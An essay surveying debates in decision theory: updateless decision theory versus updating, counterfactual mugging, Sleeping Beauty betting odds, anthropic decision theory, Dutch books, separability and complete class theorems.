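MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also applies directly to the act of paying. It requires an agent that is certain of its situation and of each action's outcome to take the action with the highest utility. An agent that has seen tails is certain that it would get $0 by refusing and lose $100 by paying, so under this principle it must refuse.

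To show how strong the principle is, MacAskill describes an agent that must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one, and would otherwise have put no bomb there. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. On the interpretation that the 2026 post makes explicit, the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. A policy of taking the left box then kills the agent with probability 10⁻²⁴, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. The best policy is therefore to take the box with the bomb in it, unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill regards this as more implausible than anything the rival theories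 recommend.

In a comment on the critique, Demski replied that the statement of the problem implies that other outcomes were possible, and that one should evaluate the agent's choice by those chances. MacAskill had anticipated an appeal to the prior and objected to it with a simpler case. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that they prefer hummus should order hummus. UDT also recommends hummus, as Demski pointed out, because the best policy by the original probabilities is to order whichever filling one turns out to like. MacAskill conflates choosing a policy by the prior with ignoring the evidence when carrying it out.

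The bomb is harder to dismiss, but Guaranteed Payoffs is also a contested principle. Once an observation has removed all uncertainty, it amounts to what economists call consequentialism, or indifference to forgone payoffs. When payoffs are non-local, even an expected-utility agent must give up at least part of either consequentialism or dynamic consistency, as the ambiguity-averse agent did with Ellsberg's urn. MacAskill keeps consequentialism and UDT keeps dynamic consistency, so neither side can treat its principle as an obvious requirement for any theory.

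### Demski's account of a decision problem

*Coherent Care* is Demski's fuller answer to the view that the two sides are asking different questions. He starts with a decision-point, his term for an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at some moment. Someone who thinks of decision theory as giving advice will call this a decision problem. Demski thinks of decision theory as designing agents, and he defines a decision problem as a function, possibly with chance elements, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world. The function may call the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but it cannot read the procedure's code.

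This last restriction answers a common complaint. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critique from June 2026, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory, and points out that they would not be better off for believing it. A reader replied that one can invent a world that punishes followers of any theory. Demski's definition excludes the torture case because the torture depends on what the agent believes about decision theory, not on what it would choose. The definition allows Omega's offer because the offer depends only on whether the agent would pay.

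We can next ask whether the agent's beliefs fit the problem. Demski's example is the smoking lesion, in which a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. But if everyone in the problem follows that advice, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates who has the lesion. The agent cannot both know that it follows causal decision theory and believe that the statistics apply to it. The problem looks consistent as a decision-point, and the mismatch appears only when one tries to put the agent into it.

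Demski therefore requires calibration. In his preferred version, observation calibration, an agent's beliefs after an observation must match the problem's true probabilities given that observation. An updating agent meets this requirement in counterfactual mugging, because whenever Omega really asks for $100, the coin has landed tails, as the agent believes. False beliefs therefore can't explain why the agent averages nothing when it could have averaged $4,950. Demski argues that if one also agrees to judge procedures by their average performance, the two sides are now offering rival procedures for the same problem, and UDT's procedure earns more.

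Both premises are open to challenge. David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person might face a problem that no fully rational agent could face, and would still need to know what to do. Demski answers that a designer has no reason to build in the flaw, though he accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken and that a realistic theory would replace calibration with guarantees about learning. The premise about average performance is more contentious. An agent that has seen tails can reasonably ask why it should care about an average that includes a payment it will never receive.

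Demski also considers a stricter requirement that suits updating agents better. Under subjective-state calibration, an agent's beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions when its decision procedure is run, including when Omega runs it only to make a prediction. Suppose Omega predicts by simulating the agent once whenever the coin lands heads. An agent asked for $100 could then be the real one after tails or the simulated one after heads. If it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950, so it pays while still updating.

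This solution is sensitive to details that should not matter. Suppose Omega charges $101, offers $100 in return, and runs two simulations on heads where one would do. An agent that counts all three calls equally assigns a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. It values paying at 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101, or $33, although the policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. A different way of counting would avoid the mistake, but Demski dislikes having to specify how to count calls in the definition of a decision problem. He regards observation calibration as the more general requirement, but allows that the two may be equally expressive.

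### The prior that the best policy needs

Demski concedes that UDT's advantage has a drawback. UDT specifies an optimal procedure for any observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. To find the right one, the agent needs a prior that the problem does not supply. Causal and evidential theories need only the agent's present beliefs, along with causal information for the causal theory.

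In counterfactual mugging, UDT's recommendation depends on the agent's prior. Let h be the probability that the prior gave to heads. Paying is the better policy if 10,000h is greater than 100(1 − h), that is, if h is above about 0.0099. Two agents who have both seen tails may now agree about everything in the world, but under UDT one should pay and the other should refuse if their priors were on different sides of that threshold. If the coin is deterministic, an agent whose prior included enough physics to predict tails would refuse.

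The prior must also cover predictors who never appear. A reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent can't ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, because No-mega's payment depends on how the agent would respond to Omega. To justify paying, the agent must assume that No-mega was improbable from the start, or that predictors who reward payers are at least as likely as those who reward refusers. Demski thinks this is a small drawback for agents that already come with a prior, as many formal models of agents do, but he counts where a real agent's prior would come from among the main problems for UDT's supporters.

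### Decisions with a shared purpose

Demski's last argument does not depend on which form of calibration one accepts. The parts of an agent normally work together, as the heart pumps blood for the rest of the body. An agent's decisions should likewise serve a common purpose, so good advice should not make them work against each other. One way to make this exact is to require that no other procedure be better from the standpoint of one decision-point without being worse from the standpoint of another.

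In the symmetric mugging, this requirement rules out refusing, because the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails both do better if both pay. It does not rule out refusing in Nesov's original problem, where paying leaves the agent who sees tails $100 poorer without compensation. To show that this agent should pay anyway, one must assume that it shares a purpose with the agent who would have seen heads. Demski does not insist on this assumption. He allows an agent to care only about the real world, and to treat learning how the coin landed as part of learning what it cares about. Such an agent may refuse to pay without any conflict among its decisions.

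How far counterfactual mugging supports treating policy choice as more basic therefore depends on one's reason for updating. Someone who defends Bayes' rule because it lets an agent carry out its best plans has to accept that here it stops the agent from doing so. For that person, the plan is more basic, and updating is justified only in problems where it recommends the same actions as the plan. Someone who defends Bayes' rule as the correct response to evidence can keep that view, because Omega's offer gives no reason to doubt that the coin landed tails. An agent can update to certainty that the coin landed tails and still pay the $100, but only if it also cares about the world where the coin landed heads. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, but this gives an agent without that concern no reason to pay.

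## Sleeping Beauty, where betting odds depend on what one values

On Sunday, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the arrangement, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is or how the coin landed. What probability should she then give to heads?

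Adam Elga, who brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 2000, answered 1/3. Beauty might be waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails, or on Tuesday after tails. The two tails wakings feel the same and belong to the same world, so she should consider them equally likely. If someone told her it was Monday, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. The two Monday wakings are therefore equally likely, so each of the three has a probability of 1/3.

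David Lewis answered 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking gives her no new information about the coin. But his answer gives the two tails wakings 1/4 each, so on learning that it is Monday, Beauty must raise her probability of heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Thirders" and "halfers" still disagree. Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, using principles that Lewis's followers accept. While dreaming, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2, but on waking she learns that the researchers woke her today, which should lower that probability.

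Halfers and thirders disagree about what Beauty learns when she wakes, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't settle the question. Her prior covers two worlds, heads and tails. "Beauty wakes at least once" is true in both, so conditioning on it leaves heads at 1/2. "I am awake now" is a self-locating fact, about her position within a world, and a prior over worlds assigns it no probability. An updating agent therefore needs an extra rule. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent keeps each world's original probability and divides it among the observers there, which makes Beauty a halfer. Under the self-indication assumption, the agent gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers it could be, which makes her a thirder.

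Forgetting was one of the two kinds of problem in which, according to AlephNeil, the ordinary procedure fails. An agent that chooses by policy doesn't need either assumption. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a ticket, at price q, that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She can't tell the wakings apart, so she must either always buy or never buy. Always buying gains 1 − q on heads and loses q twice on tails, so under the prior it is worth

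1/2 × (1 − q) − 1/2 × 2q

This is zero when q is 1/3. If the seller honours only one ticket per experiment, she loses q once on tails and breaks even at 1/2. Both calculations assign heads a probability of 1/2, and neither uses a probability that today is Monday.

### Money, chocolate and happy planets

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) looks for a definition of probability that works for every question. One candidate defines a probability as the odds at which a person is indifferent between the two sides of a bet. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 37% chance of rain will bet on rain at odds of 30% but not at 40%. Matolcsi tests this definition on Sleeping Beauty with three kinds of stake.

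In the first bet, at every waking, Beauty gains $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Her two losses on tails balance her one gain on heads, so her implied probability of heads is 1/3, as with the ticket.

Money is an unreliable unit. Someone may think hyperinflation quite likely and still prefer a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't happen to one that pays $10 if it does, since $10 would then buy very little. Matolcsi therefore replaces money with an experience. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. The value of p that makes her indifferent should be her probability of heads.

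If a second chocolate is as good as the first, even though she has forgotten the first, choosing heads is worth half a chocolate on average. Choosing the random number is worth p on heads and 2p on tails, an average of 3p/2, so she is indifferent at 1/3. But suppose that repeating an identical experience she has forgotten adds nothing. Then only the probability of having at least one chocolate matters. On tails, with a fresh random number at each waking, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)². She is indifferent when

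p/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]/2 = 1/2

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, the answer is about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition is that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, which puts him in between.

No halfer or thirder ever proposed 0.382 as the probability of heads. That figure also depends on drawing a new random number at each waking. If one number served for both days, Beauty would have at least one chocolate with probability p however the coin landed. She would then be indifferent at 1/2 if a second chocolate were worth nothing to her, while someone who valued the second as much as the first would still be indifferent at 1/3.

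The prize in Matolcsi's third bet is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. Two such planets are presumably twice as good as one, so the answer is 1/3 again. He considers this perhaps the cleanest definition, but it fails for more abstract questions. If we ask whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. If we ask how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less the more there are already.

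Matolcsi concludes that no definition of probability based on bets works in every case. He still gives probabilities for rain or hyperinflation, assuming that the world is material and not a simulation. When a question involves copies of himself, he declines to give a number and asks what bet or action is at stake. In later posts, he proposes weighing possible worlds by how much one cares about them.

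### Armstrong's coupon

Stuart Armstrong had worked out the effect of values on Beauty's bets more systematically in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. We might expect a thirder to pay up to £2/3 for it, and a halfer up to £1/2. Armstrong derives the price from her attitude to her other selves, without asking what probability she gives to tails.

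These attitudes are easier to separate if we replace the two days with two people. On heads, a machine creates one of two identical people, whom Armstrong calls Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, with equal chances for each. On tails, it creates both. They reason alike, so they both buy the coupon or both refuse it. If they buy at a price of x, Beauty values the results as follows.

| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price she will pay |
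|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically defined | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically defined | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

A selfless agent, devoted to some cause such as making paperclips, also pays up to £2/3, because tails brings its cause two payments. Selfishness has two rows in the table because it is harder to define. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her body, so she is indifferent to wins and losses in a world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists on heads as herself, since that person has the same mind, but on tails she cares only about her own share.

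In the original problem, the results for the selfless, total and average agents require only that Beauty can, on Sunday, commit her later selves to a price. The selfish results need a further assumption, because two copies who each want everything for themselves have opposed preferences, and neither will honour the other's commitments. Armstrong adds the principle that agents should decide alike whenever their linked decisions have the same possible outcomes and utilities. He accepts that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle because it seems to build in evidential reasoning, so the selfish results are less secure than the others.

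Anthropic decision theory extends the method to agents who are not identical. It relies on what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they would still decide alike if both believed it. An agent following the theory adopts any self-confirming linking that the other agent would also adopt, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong describes the theory as the version of UDT for problems about self-location.

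He applies it to the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably die out soon because each of us is more likely to belong to a small total population than to a large one. Suppose an agent values average welfare, and two independent events each have probability 1/2. One ensures humanity's survival and so makes the total number of humans ten times as large, while the other is unrelated to survival. The agent values a coupon that pays £1 if the unrelated event happens 5.5 times as highly as one that pays £1 if the event ensuring survival happens. It prefers the first coupon because £1 raises the average more when there are fewer people, but this makes it act as if it expected doom.

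### Whether such odds are probabilities

The two events are equally likely by stipulation, so that factor of 5.5 is not a ratio of their probabilities. A reader of Matolcsi's post objected in general terms that probabilities don't depend on utilities, so they work for every utility function. A farmer who wants rain and a couple planning an outdoor wedding can use the same forecast. If an agent's odds change when only its values change, the odds measure something besides likelihood.

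One can accept this objection and still hold that Beauty has a definite probability of heads, even if bets are a poor way to discover it. *Beauty and the Bets*, a post defending a halfer position, disputes the common advice to act on 1/2 when bets pay once per experiment and on 1/3 when they pay at each waking. On its account, halfers and thirders who calculate correctly arrive at the same odds, so the bets can't decide between them. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* mentions an earlier proposal by Bradley and Leitgeb that probabilities and betting odds can differ in such cases. The post rejects that proposal, but also denies that Beauty must be irrational if a bookmaker can exploit her, at least if she is a halfer.

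Armstrong draws the stronger conclusion that the usual reasons for having probabilities, including betting, stop working here. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, the coin would land heads in about 500 experiments, but only about 500 of the 1,500 wakings would follow heads. A person who wants probabilities to match long-run frequencies must first decide whether to count experiments or wakings.

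The accuracy argument for updating has the same trouble. If Beauty gives heads a probability x at every waking, and the penalty is again the squared distance from the truth, her expected total penalty is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²

This is lowest at x = 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each experiment, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. Kierland and Monton pointed out this difference in 2005. Beauty therefore has to choose between total and average inaccuracy before she can use accuracy to decide what to believe, much as Armstrong's agents differ over total and average welfare.

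Elga appeals to the symmetry of the two tails wakings and to what Beauty should believe on learning that it is Monday. His argument does not rely on bets, frequencies or accuracy, so a thirder who finds it convincing can accept that betting odds vary with values and still maintain that the evidence supports 1/3.

### Updating agents that make the same bets

An updating Beauty can also reach the best policy for the $1 ticket on heads, but Rachael Briggs showed in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that this depends on pairing the right rule for self-locating belief with the right decision theory. A causal decision theorist considers only the ticket in front of her. An evidential decision theorist takes her purchase as evidence that she also buys at any other waking, so she counts the loss on tails twice.

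| Beauty's combination | Value of buying at price q | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 1/3 × (1 − q) − 2/3 × q | 1/3 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 × (1 − q) − 1/2 × 2q | 1/3 |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 × (1 − q) − 1/2 × q | 1/2 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 × (1 − q) − 2/3 × 2q | 1/5 |

The first two combinations agree with the best policy, and a bookmaker can exploit the other two. Christopher Hitchcock found a Dutch book against causal halfers. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds. At each waking, she bets $10 on heads at even odds, which a causal halfer considers fair. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $20, so she loses $5 either way. Briggs later found a Dutch book against evidential thirders. Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds on Sunday, and at each waking she takes a bet that costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. An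 evidential thirder counts the payouts from both tails wakings, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10, or zero, and she also loses $5 either way. In both cases, adding a small bonus to each bet would make her prefer to accept it. Under Briggs's assumptions, a bookmaker cannot construct such a book against either of the first two combinations.

Armstrong notes that if a causal thirder and an evidential halfer make the same bets, one can't infer either Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from her behaviour. The result also weakens the case for UDT, because an agent can update on waking and still follow the best policy.

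But the pairings don't always lead to the best plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats such pairings as equilibrium concepts, alternatives to choosing the best plan in advance. In an equilibrium, the agent has no reason to depart from its plan at any one decision, though a better plan may exist. Suppose that on tails Beauty wins $10 if she presses button A at both wakings, $4 if she presses B at both, and nothing if she mixes them. A causal thirder who expects to press B at the other waking will press B now, and so may win $4 instead of $10.

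Irrelevant details can lead evidential halfers to misprice bets. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a red paper on one day and a blue one on the other, in an order that depends on a die roll. If she sees red, she can rule out heads with blue on Monday, which leaves three of the four equally likely combinations of coin and die. Even a halfer who conditions on having seen red at some waking then gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she still expects to make the same choice on seeing blue, she counts the loss on tails twice and will pay only 1/5 for a ticket worth 1/3. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) argues that in a variant of the problem evidential decision theorists can be exploited whether they are halfers or thirders.

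The evidential halfer must also care equally about everyone in her situation. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post from 2024, gives an example where this matters. Ten people are in a room. God gives a red jacket to one of them at random if a coin lands heads, and to all ten if it lands tails. Anyone with a jacket may take a bet that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish halfer with a jacket still assigns heads a probability of 1/2, so she accepts for any C above zero. But before the jackets are handed out, the expected value to each person of accepting if given a jacket is 0.05 × (1 + C) − 0.5 dollars, which is negative when C is below 9.

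The post defends evidential decision theory combined with self-indication, the combination that Briggs's bets exploit. Its author doesn't claim that this agent always follows the best policy. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet. If she wakes without having committed, she believes that tails is likely enough to make the bet worth taking, and the author sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday. More fundamentally, the author thinks beliefs about a coin need reasons of their own, and finds it bizarre to adjust them to suit one's decision theory or degree of altruism.

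That complaint applies to anyone who adopts a pairing because it avoids losses, since they are choosing beliefs to fit the best policy. A thirder persuaded by Elga's argument has an independent reason for 1/3 and can accept that that credence sometimes leads to worse bets.

### Why the case does not carry over to the weather

Beauty's odds depend on her values because she makes two decisions on tails and one on heads. The umbrella commuter makes one decision in each world, so has no payoffs to add up or average within a world. Suppose that before hearing the forecast, the commuter can choose between a chocolate if it rains and a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If a chocolate is worth c, the options are worth 0.3c and pc, so the commuter is indifferent when p is 0.3, however much they like chocolate.

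Even if a large universe contains many copies of the commuter, making ordinary questions self-locating too, the betting odds on rain need not depend on what one values. Suppose there are n copies whatever the weather, and they all share one random number. Someone who adds up the chocolates compares 0.3nc with pnc, and someone for whom repeats add nothing compares 0.3c with pc, so both are indifferent at 0.3. In Beauty's case, a shared number gave 1/3 and 1/2 because the number of wakings depends on the coin she is betting on. Matolcsi says that the dependence on values returns whenever one reasons about simulations or infinite universes, but to extend the argument to rain, one would have to show that the number of copies differs between rainy and dry worlds.

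Even Beauty's bets depend on a probability for the coin. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the $1 ticket would break even at about 0.82 instead of 1/3, with no change in what she values. Matolcsi's and Armstrong's calculations for Beauty all use a probability of 1/2 for heads. They show that an agent can choose a policy without assigning a probability to its being Monday, but they don't show how to choose one without a probability for heads.

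## An agent with a utility function over all worlds at once and no probabilities

cousin_it, replying to Abram Demski, described an agent that has only a utility function over the combined outcomes of all possible worlds. The agent assigns no probabilities to those worlds, so it has none even for a fair coin landing heads. It follows UDT, so it doesn't need to update on observations.

To make this exact, number the worlds from 1 to n, and write xᵢ(π) for what happens in world i if the agent follows policy π. Each policy produces one list, with one entry per world. The agent has a function U that assigns a number to every such list, and it follows this rule:

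π* = the policy π for which U(x₁(π), …, xₙ(π)) is greatest; on observing o, do π*(o)

In cousin_it's version, U can be any function of the list. The usual UDT formula is a special case in which U multiplies each world's utility by its prior probability and adds up the results.

### Choosing between lists

Suppose there are two worlds, and a ticket costs $6 and pays $10 in the first world only. Buying it gives the list (4, −6), the net gain in dollars in each world, and refusing gives (0, 0). An agent with U(x, y) = x + y values buying at −2, so it refuses. An agent with U(x, y) = 2x + y values buying at 2, so it buys. A Bayesian might say that the second agent considers the first world twice as likely as the second world. But the agent doesn't need that belief to choose, because it only needs to prefer one list to the other.

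If the agent instead sees which world it is in before it decides, it has four policies, which give (4, −6), (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, −6). The list (4, 0) comes from buying in the first world only, and no other list is better in either world. Both agents therefore choose that policy, as would any agent that always prefers more money in each world. When the agent sees that it is in the first world, it looks up the action its policy assigns to that observation and buys. It doesn't raise the probability of the first world to 1, because it doesn't assign probabilities to worlds.

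In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying gives (x, y) = (10,000, −100), where x is the payoff in the heads world and y is the payoff in the tails world. Refusing gives (0, 0). Neither policy is better in both worlds, so the choice depends on the utility function U. An agent with U = x + y pays, and one with U = x + 200y refuses.

To say that the second agent is wrong because the coin is fair, we have to define "fair" as a property of U, since there are no probabilities. Perhaps it means that swapping the two entries of a list leaves its value unchanged. This condition excludes x + 200y but allows U(x, y) = min(x, y), the smaller of the two entries. An agent with this function refuses to pay Omega however large the prize.

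### A ranking that no weights fit

The agent with U = min(x, y) is indifferent between (5, 1) and (3, 1), since both are worth 1. But it prefers (5, 9), worth 5, to (3, 9), worth 3. In both cases it is choosing between 5 and 3 in the first world, with the second world held fixed. Its preference between them depends on what happens in the second world, so it violates separability.

No probabilities can reproduce this ranking, even if the agent has a different utility function for each world. Suppose it ranked each list (x, y) by p × u(x) + q × v(y), for some weights p and q and utility functions u and v. The second term is the same for (5, 1) and (3, 1), so indifference between them would require p × u(5) to equal p × u(3). But preferring (5, 9) to (3, 9) would require p × u(5) to be greater than p × u(3).

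In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai argues that an agent can violate this condition, which decision theorists usually call independence, without becoming a money pump, an agent that can be exploited by getting it to pay repeatedly to go round in a circle of trades. He says that being a money pump generally requires circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and that an agent can violate independence without having them. Dai is responding to an argument by Yudkowsky that anyone who violates independence would become a money pump. The argument seems to him to assume an agent that violates independence but still tries to maximise expected utility, and such an agent unsurprisingly behaves inconsistently.

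The min agent cannot have circular preferences, because U gives every list a single number. It also carries out the plan it chose at the start, so a bookmaker can't profit from a change of mind. But it can't use the shortcut that made the umbrella decision easy. Even after seeing that it is in the first world, it must work out what its policy does in other worlds before it can tell whether 5 is worth more than 3.

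### What it takes to get probabilities back

Economists have long studied rankings of lists, usually with goods or attributes in place of worlds. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of flats, each described by its size, location and monthly cost, so one flat might be ⟨40 m², central, £500⟩. Whether the entries are worlds or attributes, one can ask when the value of a list is the sum of separate values for its entries.

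Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, gave the classic answer. For worlds, his theorem requires that the agent's preferences about what happens in any group of worlds be independent of what happens in the rest. At least three worlds must matter to the agent. Its preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the possible outcomes in each world must form a connected range, as amounts of money do. If all this holds, there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that the agent ranks lists by

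f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

These functions are unique, except that one may multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each.

With only two worlds, separability is too weak. Suppose an agent always prefers more in either world, whatever happens in the other. It is indifferent between (1, 2) and (2, 1), and between (2, 3) and (3, 2), but it prefers (1, 3) to (3, 1). If it ranked lists by a sum, the two indifferences would mean that

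f₁(1) + f₂(2) = f₁(2) + f₂(1)

f₁(2) + f₂(3) = f₁(3) + f₂(2)

Adding these and cancelling gives f₁(1) + f₂(3) = f₁(3) + f₂(1), so the agent should also be indifferent between (1, 3) and (3, 1). With three or more worlds, the condition on groups rules out such patterns. The ambiguity-averse bettor violated that condition with Ellsberg's urn, because the bettor's preference between prizes for black and red depended on what yellow paid.

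Continuity and connectedness ensure that the agent can always make up for a small loss in one world with a small gain in another, which makes the worlds comparable. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, extended Debreu's theorem, used the result to characterise expected utility, and argued that an algebraic approach is preferable to the topological one. Algebraic versions replace connectedness with a condition called solvability, which directly requires that such compensating changes exist. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* points out that states of health generally don't satisfy solvability, although money and length of life can. The classical theorems therefore don't cover an agent whose worlds contain only a few possible outcomes, such as survival and death, even if its preferences are separable.

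Even a utility function that is a sum of one term per world doesn't give probabilities. Suppose the sum is f₁(x) + f₂(y), where f₁(x) = x, f₂(y) = √y, and x and y are the dollars the agent has in each world. Starting from zero, gaining $1 adds 1 in either world, but gaining $100 adds 100 in the first and 10 in the second. If we read these values as odds, the first world has a probability of 1/2 when the stake is $1 and 10/11 when it is $100. To get weights that don't vary with the stakes, we must also assume that utility has the same scale in every world, so that each fᵢ is a single function u multiplied by a constant pᵢ. Dividing the constants by their sum then gives numbers that add up to 1, as a prior must. Without that assumption, we can increase a world's weight and shrink its utilities to match without changing any of the agent's choices.

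Dai encountered the difference between the two assumptions in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, where he imagined three boxes. Two are free and transparent, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange, depending on a coin toss. Dai claimed that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to take the opaque box, but a UDT agent may, because it may prefer getting different fruits in the two worlds to getting the same fruit in both. He added that such an agent can't be said to have a belief about which world is real.

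He later noticed that this was a mistake, because an agent with separable preferences might like apples if the coin lands heads and oranges if it lands tails, and would then pay for a box that matched. Separability only prevents it from preferring both opaque boxes, the matching one and its reverse, to both transparent ones. The original claim also requires each fruit to be equally good however the coin lands, which is the assumption of a common scale. A reader objected that ordinary utility functions can favour a varied diet. But elsewhere in the discussion Dai specified that the universe ends as soon as the agent has eaten the fruit, so the only variety is between worlds.

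### The complete class theorem

Separability is a substantial assumption. Complete class theorems appear to derive probabilities from a weaker one, that an agent should not pass up an improvement with no downside. abramdemski prefers these theorems to Dutch books and money pumps because he sees no reason why an agent's real decisions must be consistent with what it would do in hypothetical bets. In a complete class argument, the better option is available in the decision the agent actually faces.

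A decision rule assigns an action, possibly a random one, to each observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. If there are finitely many worlds and actions, and the agent may choose at random between rules, then every admissible rule maximises expected utility under some prior. Conversely, any rule that maximises expected utility under a prior giving every world a positive probability is admissible.

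abramdemski's example has two worlds and four actions. Three of the actions are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), and each of these dominates the fourth. None of the three dominates another, but no prior recommends (2, 2), because under any prior either (1, 10) or (10, 1) has an expected utility of 5.5 or more. The conflict disappears once the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1). That is worth 5.5 on average in each world, so it dominates (2, 2).

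The proof represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are its values in the two worlds. Because the agent can mix rules, the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. If a rule is admissible, no reachable point is better in one world without being worse in the other. One can therefore draw a straight line through the rule's point, with all the reachable points on or below it and all the improvements above it, and the slope of this line gives the prior.

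abramdemski at first claimed that this prior gives every world a positive probability. The commenter jessicata found a counterexample, in which a forecaster always gives heads a probability of zero and pays the squared distance from the truth. This forecaster pays nothing on tails, where any other forecast would cost something, so no other forecast dominates it. But only a prior that rules out heads recommends it. abramdemski accepted the correction.

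A more serious objection, from jessicata, is that such a proof shows only that an admissible choice can be described afterwards as maximizing some weighted sum. The agent need not have used a weighted sum to find it. abramdemski basically agreed.

The min agent shows this if it can toss coins and values the result in each world at its average. Offered (10, 1) and (1, 10), it mixes them evenly to get 5.5 in each world, and the prior that fits this choice gives each world 1/2. Offered (4, 1) and (1, 10), it takes the first with probability 3/4 to get 3.25 in each world, and the only prior that fits this choice gives 3/4 to the first world. Only the options differ between the two problems. A UDT agent chooses one policy for its whole life, so a single prior could fit everything it does, but that prior would have been different if the agent had been offered other options.

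The theorem also assumes probabilities from the start. To value a coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) at 5.5 in each world, the agent must already treat the coin as having a probability of 1/2. abramdemski proposes to avoid this by including the coin in the description of the worlds. Each of the two worlds then splits in two, so the mixed strategy gives the list (10, 1, 1, 10) and the safe action gives (2, 2, 2, 2). Neither list dominates the other entry by entry, so an agent that ranks lists by their smallest entry keeps the safe action without passing up a free improvement. To get numerical utilities from the divided worlds, abramdemski uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences, so the argument still depends on separability.

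### Merging two agents

cousin_it had a use for combined outcomes beyond simplicity. Suppose two agents with utility functions U and V merge into one, and the merger is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one without being worse for the other. He claimed that the merged agent must behave as if it maximised aU + bV for some numbers a and b. The theory provides no way to choose a and b, he added.

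The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. abramdemski points out that replacing worlds with people turns the complete class theorem into a version of Harsanyi's, since both concern compromises among several rankings. The prior becomes a set of weights on people. As jessicata noted, the weights need not be equal, so the theorem doesn't support equal concern for everyone.

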